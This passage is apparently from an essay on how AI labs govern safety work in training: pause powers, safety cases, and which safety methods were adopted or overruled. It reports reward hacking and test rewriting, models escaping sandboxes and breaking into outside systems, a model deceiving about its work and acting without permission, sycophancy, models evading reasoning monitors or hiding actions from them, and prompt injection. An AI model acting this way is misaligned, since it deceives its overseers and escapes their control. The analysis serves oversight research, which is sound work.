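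The effect on publication is harder to judge. Google has an obvious reason to publish less than it did in 2017, since OpenAI built its business on an idea Google had published. Some of Meta's open research has survived the reorganisations. In July 2026 Meta was still promoting SAM and DINO, two of its openly available image models, in *Reimagining Independence*, an article about robots that assist people with disabilities. That shows Meta still values the results of its open research, but it doesn't show how much freedom its researchers have to start similar projects. Comparing each lab's papers and long-running projects before and after the reorganisations would give better evidence than either company's publicity.

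Google has moved responsibility staff both towards its models and away from them. In 2024 Pichai transferred teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built". In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. It also reported that some employees feared the team would be less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

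## Who decides how an AI model is trained

Moving a safety team closer to the models, as Google did with responsibility staff in 2024, doesn't give the team authority over the people who train those models. How much a safety method would burden the people doing the training depends on the stage of the training pipeline where it's used.

Suppose a developer's coding model, when asked to repair a program, sometimes rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. The safety team could try to stop this at any of seven steps: data, pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning, testing, release and monitoring. Developers publish little about which team is responsible for each step, so the teams named here are the usual ones and will vary between companies.

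### From raw text to a monitored model

The developer first collects a vast amount of text and computer code, which a data or pretraining team normally chooses. The safety team might ask them to remove pages that explain how to fool automated tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists research on filtering pretraining data for safety. Someone has to pay for the computing power to check every page, and the filter will make mistakes. A filter that wrongly removes 1% of a 10-trillion-word collection discards 100 billion useful words.

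In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or part of a word, throughout this text. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. By the end, the model contains a great deal of information but doesn't reliably follow instructions. The pretraining team could give some material more weight, but if they change their minds halfway through, they may have to start again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) partly credits changes to pretraining for the better behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but doesn't describe those changes.

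A post-training team usually runs fine-tuning on examples, which trains the model on worked answers and needs much less data and less computing power than pretraining. The safety team could add answers in which the model admits that it couldn't fix the program, but too many cautious examples could teach a model to give up on problems it could have solved. Anthropic's researchers also trained a model on examples of cheating but worded each request to ask for cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat.

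Reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use the term "environment" for a task together with its tools and grader.

The grader determines whether cheating scores higher than honest work. Suppose a success earns one point, and an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time while rewriting the tests always works. The model then averages 0.3 points for honest work and 1 for cheating. If a checker gives zero to the cheating it catches, it must catch more than 70% for honest work to score higher. If the grader instead takes away a point for caught cheating, catching just over 35% is enough. But a checker that often flags honest solutions as cheating will make the model worse at its job.

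Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on how much damage can result from reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. The company trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attack other systems. Before this training, it did not behave nearly as badly. Whoever controls the training environments therefore has a lot of influence over the model's behavior. At Anthropic, the engineers who build environments own them, and separate teams check their quality.

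Safety teams often run their own tests, so they need less cooperation at this step. They can give the model a task it can't solve honestly and see what it does. OpenAI did this with very hard cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

Tests delay a release and can miss serious problems. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, because an outside partner had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release. It had never tested the models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the exercise was real.

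Senior executives usually decide whether to release a model, and they can hold it back or restrict who uses it. For example, OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions. Such limits can reduce sales, and they don't remove any tendency the model has to cheat.

Finally, other programs can monitor the model's reasoning and actions during training and after release. Safety and security teams usually run this monitoring, but they need computers that other teams also want. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses. With a fixed supply of computers, a team whose work is monitored would get only about 83% as much done.

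### Four powers over training

A safety team with a good idea for one of these steps may have the power to advise leaders before they decide, block a release, change training data or objectives (for example, by rewriting a grader without the environment owner's consent), or stop a training run already under way.

A team that can only block releases acts after the company has paid for the training, and it can't protect anyone from a model that is still in the lab. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

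The three companies' safety frameworks and recent announcements only partly show who holds these powers. In the table, "unclear" means that these sources don't establish who holds the power.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Safety Advisory Group | Outside reviewers of its risk reports, among others | Safety councils review response plans (2025 text) |
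| Block release | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee | Unclear; high-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (2025 text) | Unclear; the councils approve response plans (2025 text) |
| Change training data or objectives | Unclear | Unclear in the policy; in practice, RL environments had to pass a review in 2026 | Unclear |
| Stop a training run | Safety, security and research teams, after an unresolved alert | Unclear; the company says it is free to pause | Unclear |

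Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can approve a release or ask for more testing or stronger protection, but leadership makes the final decision. The group therefore has only the first of the four powers.

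The framework applies during training only if a model reaches the Critical level, at which it could open up entirely new routes to severe harm. OpenAI then has to make the model safe enough during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, mainly covers models already in use.

OpenAI added a more direct way to stop training in August 2026. When a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert. Unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The safety team therefore doesn't have to persuade the others first that the violation is real. But the alert can take up to 30 minutes to arrive, so a model might continue for an hour. It also isn't clear whether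 the safety team could pause a run over the research team's objections.

By November OpenAI had also built a system called the Control Room. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

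An off switch is useful only if someone notices the problem. In October the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

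GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained a much firmer promise to pause development and release if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Since version 3.1, released in April, the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. This answers the objection that a pause isn't in the rules, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pause.

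Later that month, version 3.2 of the policy gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of Anthropic's board. Anthropic (2026) says the Trust can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and the company needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Employees also have more ways to report possible breaches of the policy. These changes make it harder for management to ignore advice, but they don't let the Trust or employees alter a training run.

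*All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a rule from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The rule lists three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so a reader can't tell which of them have to agree. Google has since changed who runs DeepMind and moved a responsibility team out of it, which may have changed how the councils work.

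The power to change training data or objectives is the hardest to find in these documents, though many safety methods depend on it. The frameworks mostly concern dangerous capabilities and whether the protections around them are good enough. A company can follow them closely without changing any of the graders used in training.

### What stopped training in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work several times in 2026.

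| When | Decision | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview | Signs of reward hacking during the run |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month | New environments were arriving faster than it could check them |
| By 20 July | OpenAI suspended internal use of a long-running model | Failures that its tests had missed |
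| 7 August | OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of new security standards | The Critical level in its framework |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra |
| August | Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks | Claude's break-ins during tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet |
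| Late September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Reported 1 December | Anthropic delayed pretraining of new models by six weeks | Not an incident, according to Anthropic |

Only the decision of 7 August clearly followed a written rule. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after a few days of testing the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It paused any work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, so it acted earlier than its framework strictly required. OpenAI also decided for itself when the protections were good enough, and restarted its largest RL run on 28 August.

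Most of the other decisions came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a new model encountered failures that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had learned, and then restored limited access. On 18 August, OpenAI said it needed an approach beyond its current framework.

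In September a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, although OpenAI had already tightened its security after the Hugging Face break-in. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, but in response to the incident it now keeps its most advanced models off the internet while they train, until it thinks its protections are adequate.

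Anthropic's decisions in February and April came months before it disclosed any break-ins. During the Mythos Preview run, the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from before these habits appeared, and changed the training environments. It lost three days of training, far less than it would have lost by starting again.

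The April freeze dealt with a more general problem. Anthropic had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which might teach a model to hide what it is doing. The company rebuilt the system and asked the environments' owners to test and repair their work. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and required every repaired one to pass a new review before it could enter another run. During those weeks, at least, the quality and monitoring teams had some real control over what the model learned from.

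Human reviewers still dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say whether the reviewers worked for the environments' owners, so it's unclear whether this was a case of a receiving team refusing advice. Automated monitors do raise false alarms, and the reviewers had many warnings to judge. Anthropic has since made the warnings harder to dismiss.

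### Who made the decisions

In their accounts of these events, both companies mostly write "we", which could mean the chief executive, a committee or the head of a research team. The most clearly identified decision-maker is Anthropic's security team, which in early April directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from pretraining or RL to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

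Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presents these transfers alongside the pauses that followed the incidents, but Anthropic's account dates the start of the effort to months earlier. The company feared that its defences were falling behind its exposure to attack. Product and research teams gave way without anyone having to prove that harm had occurred. But the security team's temporary authority is different from giving an alignment team a permanent say over training objectives.

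GPT-6.1 Astra may be a case of a safety team blocking a release. The Wall Street Journal's report, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, says researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The report doesn't say whether Jain made the decision not to release the model, recommended it or only explained it.

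The decision was also fairly easy to accept. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A coding assistant that lies about its work is a bad product as well as an unsafe one. The model's predecessor had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more RL, so it didn't have to discard the pretraining. A better test of the safety team's power would be a model that customers wanted but the team considered dangerous.

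OpenAI later cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI didn't say what score would have been good enough, so an outsider can't tell whether the model failed a fixed standard or executives weighed the results case by case.

### Requiring a safety case before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes a more general rule that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that a developer should be able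 to explain why its system is safe enough to develop or release, and counted training as part of development.

Anthropic's policy already had a similar but narrower requirement. Once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research, the company had to describe the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it. The company published a report on the risks anyway. OpenAI's proposal would avoid arguments over whether a model had crossed a threshold, because it would cover every frontier RL run.

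IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a proposal under which several senior managers, including a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case. Any one of them could veto the training run, so the head of safety could stop training, not just advise.

More vetoes also mean more mistaken ones. Suppose three managers judge independently, and each stops half of the dangerous runs and 10% of the safe ones. Together they would stop 87.5% of the dangerous runs but about 27% of the safe ones. If all three are pressed to meet the same deadline, their judgements won't be independent, and the extra vetoes will add less protection than this.

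OpenAI also wants the managers in charge of a training run to be judged in their performance reviews on the run's safety case and any incidents. This could matter as much as the vetoes. A research lead would have a personal reason to use the safety team's work, as a division manager does after paying for research, and might ask for help before the run begins.

OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They do cover training objectives, since OpenAI recommends that graders penalise reward hacking and never see the model's step-by-step reasoning. But these are recommendations, and they don't authorise a safety team to impose a new grader.

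By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and wider release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These judgements "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves it unclear when the group has to see a decision. A review between stages can also come too late to change a reinforcement learning run.

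On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for standards that all developers would share. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass an agreed level of capability. OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. A safety team could argue for a pause much more easily if rivals had to pause too.

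Agreeing on the level would be difficult. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the numbers are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments might play.

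## Which safety research AI developers adopted, delayed or overruled

A safety team with little formal authority can get a method into a model if the people who train the model want to use it. Five cases from OpenAI and Anthropic differ in who produced the research and who had to accept it. They aren't a representative sample, because developers rarely announce that they have rejected a safety method. Outsiders mostly hear of rejections when somebody resigns or a release goes wrong.

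| Case | Who produced the result | Who had to accept it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional training and deliberative alignment | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI | Teams that fine-tune the models | Both companies adopted their method |
| Superalignment | A separate research team at OpenAI | Executives who allocated computing power | OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months |
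| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Expert testers | Whoever approved the launch | OpenAI launched anyway, then withdrew the update within days |
| Hiding a model's reasoning from graders | Researchers who study monitoring | Everyone who builds a grader | Both companies accepted the rule, but Anthropic broke it by accident |
| Fixes found by automated researchers | A team of researchers, mostly at Anthropic | Anthropic's post-training staff | Nobody has reported using one in a released model |

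### Two methods that went into products

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answers and rewrites them to fit a written list of principles. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the better one more likely. The method saves work for the staff who use it, because far fewer people have to read and label harmful answers.

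WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) reports that Anthropic later wrote a much longer document, of about 14,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and used it in the supervised training of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic confirmed this only after Richard Weiss, an outside researcher, had extracted the text from the model. A developer can therefore adopt a method without the public knowing.

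The approach was still in use in 2026. According to *Claude's Constitution*, a set of online notes about the constitution, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports scores for the model's adherence to it on 15 dimensions, and the model did relatively badly on the constitution's absolute limits. According to the system card, Claude also can't judge the constitution independently, because the constitution helped form the values Claude would use to do so.

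OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to recall them and reason about them before it answers. If someone asks how to pick a lock, for example, the model first considers what the rules allow. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) reported that OpenAI had used the method on its o-series, its first reasoning models. Those models already learned to think before answering, so the method used an ability that OpenAI was developing anyway. The laser printer had a similar advantage at Xerox because it built on the company's copier technology.

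OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still says that reasoning helps the company's models follow its policies. This is consistent with deliberative alignment, but the description is too brief to show how much of the 2024 method OpenAI kept.

OpenAI has also adopted GPT-Red, an AI system that attacks models during training so that they learn to resist. One kind of attack is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. In OpenAI's tests, 0.21% of these attacks succeeded against Astra, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor.

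A customer is unlikely to let an AI agent read her email if any message could take control of it. Better resistance to such attacks makes the product easier to sell, and so does getting the model to follow sensible rules. These methods don't show whether a developer would accept a safety method that made its product slower, more expensive or less popular.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

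In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this effort. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Most of the company's earlier alignment team joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

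The company said it would provide the computing power over the next four years. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether this meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or very little until the fourth. The promised amount was also fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total three years later.

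About six people who knew the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that its share of computing power came out of the company's ordinary quarterly budget and never came close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of chips had held up its more ambitious ideas.

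Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever left. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OODA Loop quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its members, about 25 people. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, wrote that the company would fold the team's work into its broader research.

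Sam Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, and more attention to models already in development than to theories about future ones. In Kahn's account of their reply, they did not dispute the missing computing power. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name. The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence. Another said it had existed from the start. Both accounts could be right, but if the shortage existed from the start, the quarrel on the board can't fully explain it.

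Unlike the Alto and System R, Superalignment had no finished method for anyone to reject. The refusals came earlier, when the researchers needed resources for experiments. An executive with too few chips could reasonably have given them to products that already had customers rather than to research on systems that didn't exist yet. Someone who expected those systems within a few years would have found this reckless. Either way, Arora and colleagues' point that long-term research in corporate labs needs a protector applies. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win it computing power.

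### Safety staff move into research

OpenAI kept reorganising its safety staff. It closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader resigned, and its mission alignment team in early 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the mission alignment team Superalignment's successor. But Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes it as seven people whose job was to promote the company's mission, so its closure is weak evidence about what happens to technical research.

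OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety and a co-author of the deliberative alignment paper. Johannes Heidecke, another co-author and the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and products. Critics replied that a safety team inside research would have less independence and find it harder to delay a product.

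The Financial Times reported the next month that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The article gives a reasonable argument for the change, which is that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten. It also points out that no single team now has a complete view of the risks.

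Both sides may be right about different kinds of work. Researchers who sit with the people training a model will probably find it easier to get a better dataset or grader into use, but they may find it harder to tell their own boss that the model shouldn't be released. Outsiders can't check this unless OpenAI publishes how many methods it adopted and how many launches it stopped, before and after July 2026.

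### A flattering model passes its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The company's own review, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives a likely cause. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, then weights the scores. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI thinks this score and other changes together weakened the effect of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

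Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the users' score counts for a quarter as much as the main score, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.925 to 0.825. If it counts for more than half as much, the flattering answer does. A small change in weights can change which kind of answer the model learns to give. OpenAI had also tested many of its changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement.

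The combined model did well on automated tests. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

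OpenAI trusted the user data and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". Companies rarely describe such decisions so openly. But OpenAI wrote its review after the outcome was known, and it doesn't say how often testers have vague doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. If testers have doubts about most updates, a rule to stop each time would hold up most updates. Failing to use the research is a clearer fault, since a sycophancy test would have given OpenAI a measure of the testers' concern to weigh against the users' approval.

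OpenAI corrected the problem extremely quickly by the standards of Xerox or IBM. It completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then started adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and promised to treat bad behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. Until then, it had used tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) more to track progress than to stop releases. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was deceptive, which is consistent with its promise.

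### Keeping graders from reading the reasoning

Monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. If the grader used in training penalizes the model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn either not to cheat or to cheat without writing about it. In the second case, the reasoning will look clean and the monitor will become much less useful. Safety researchers therefore want graders to score only what the model does.

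A grader that could read the model's reasoning might detect that the model had guessed a correct answer, or penalise a bad plan before the model carried it out. Under the rule, the training team gives up that information so that the people who monitor the model can trust its reasoning later.

Both companies accepted the argument. OpenAI recommends the rule and says that preserving its ability to monitor reasoning is a core goal of its research programme. Anthropic had trouble carrying out the rule and accidentally trained on the model's reasoning.

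Lapses are likely when so many people have to follow a rule. If 100 people each build one training environment, and each has a 1% chance of exposing the reasoning to a grader by mistake, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. The workers in Gomory's factory example also failed to follow their process exactly, though they had not rejected it. A shared system that hides the reasoning from every grader would prevent more lapses than asking each person to remember the rule.

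Following the rule against showing graders a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The company found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. These differences from its predecessor don't show that a grader had seen Astra's reasoning, because a more capable model might gain the same control in other ways.

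### Fixes found by automated researchers

A model's reasoning still gave Anthropic's monitors a good deal of information in an experiment the company published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 act as safety researchers and try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small models from other organisations.

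Five copies worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could then read the others' results and try again. The copies were not allowed to train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

The score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. A method that raised a model from 40 to 70 out of 100 closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of several tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions and takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

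For all ten problems, the best methods worked on a test the automated researchers had never seen. They still helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large. The comparison with people is harder to interpret. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six human researchers closed 20%. But Anthropic also says Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The people had up to eight hours and one attempt, while the automated researchers' result was the best of about 150.

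In a second experiment, much closer to product development, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the same ten problems in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training.

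Neither Chen and colleagues nor Anthropic reports that any of these fixes went into a released model, and Anthropic says it plans more work on production-grade models. Anthropic might have used one without saying so, as it did with the long document behind Opus 4.5. But the post-training staff had little reason to replace their own procedure with one that scored seven points lower, even if it used far fewer resources.

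They would have other good reasons to wait. The experiment covered ten problems and a few measures of ability, so a fix might have harmed something nobody measured. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning runs on other tasks, which a commercial model may well need. Similarly, a pump division would ask whether the physicist's film could survive years of vibration.

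*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Even honest automated researchers might make errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and a developer would then confidently release a dangerous model. The paper mainly concerns research that is hard to check. Chen and colleagues chose problems with established tests partly to avoid this difficulty, so their results don't address it.

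Monitors found the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the researcher resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a test's format or disguised a forbidden plan. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning.

An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, while the human participants received $150 an hour. Research this cheap could make acceptance the main obstacle. Chen and colleagues required a short paper for every method so that people could understand and check it, but reading the papers still takes time. If a post-training engineer needed one working day to check each of the 1,601 methods, the job would take more than six years.

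### How far the comparison with corporate labs holds

Superalignment most resembled a central corporate lab. It had a long-term goal, others controlled its budget, and it could not make executives keep their promise. Other safety staff also had to appeal to executives. According to Fortune (2024), Murati often had to settle arguments between OpenAI's safety researchers and its commercial staff.

The people who receive a safety method also tend to bear its costs. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever a customer's request lets it use tools, and says this takes significant computing power. That computing power could otherwise serve more customers. A product manager would see the cost every month but never see most of the accidents the monitoring prevented. The manager of IBM's database business could at least compare a new product's sales with its cost.

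The comparison is much weaker at other points. The pump company has to find suppliers and equip a factory before it can sell the physicist's invention, whereas Sonnet 5's best fix was a small set of training examples. An AI developer may only need to test the new data and pay for a training run it had already planned. But testing for side effects can be expensive when one change affects everything the model does.

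AI developers also release new models every few months, so a method left out of one model can go into the next. Xerox's researchers waited almost five years from the refusal of the Alto III to the launch of the Star. But short cycles leave less time to examine a new method. Mark Chen said in his July 2026 memo that faster training and shorter release cycles had made it harder than ever to coordinate safety work (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026).

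The strongest objection is that many safety researchers also help to build the product. OODA Loop notes that Leike had worked on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier model. Anthropic's alignment work includes some of the environments that train its commercial models. When the company investigated its models' break-ins, it found that biased reasoning had become less common in its production models over time. Its hypothesis was that newer training environments, including those for alignment, were responsible. It also added a test with no permitted solution to its pre-release checks. These researchers look more like the Bell Labs engineers who worked inside Western Electric's factories than like PARC's staff in Palo Alto.

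Safety teams therefore include people in very different positions. Someone who designs training data for the next model may face hardly any barrier to getting it used, but a researcher who wants a large share of the computing power for work on future systems, or wants to hold back a model that users like, depends on executives much as PARC did.

### Where a rejected safety method can go

When Xerox turned down an invention, a researcher could sometimes start a company to sell it. It would be difficult to start a company to sell a rule about what graders may read, because only the few organisations that train advanced models can use it, and each can copy the idea once it has heard about it. A refused safety method might therefore disappear, unlike Ethernet and PostScript.

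Researchers can take their ideas to a rival, though. Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, went to Anthropic in 2024, while Sutskever started his own company. Fortune (2024) also lists Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote Anthropic's study of automated researchers, among those who had left OpenAI. In 2023, training AI systems to do alignment research was one of the three main aims of Leike's team at OpenAI. An earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), had Claude look for ways in which weak models could supervise stronger ones, a subject close to that of Superalignment's December 2023 paper.

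The departures may not have caused this. OpenAI had published both its plans and the paper, so Anthropic could have followed them without hiring anyone from OpenAI, just as Oracle's founders learned from IBM's papers. In either case, the work continued after OpenAI dissolved the team.

Xerox lost possible sales when other companies used its ideas, but a safety researcher may be delighted if a competitor adopts her method. Anthropic has published the software for its automated researchers so that other developers can use it on their own models. Competitors still choose what to adopt, though, and a method that one company rejected because it was expensive will be expensive for them too.

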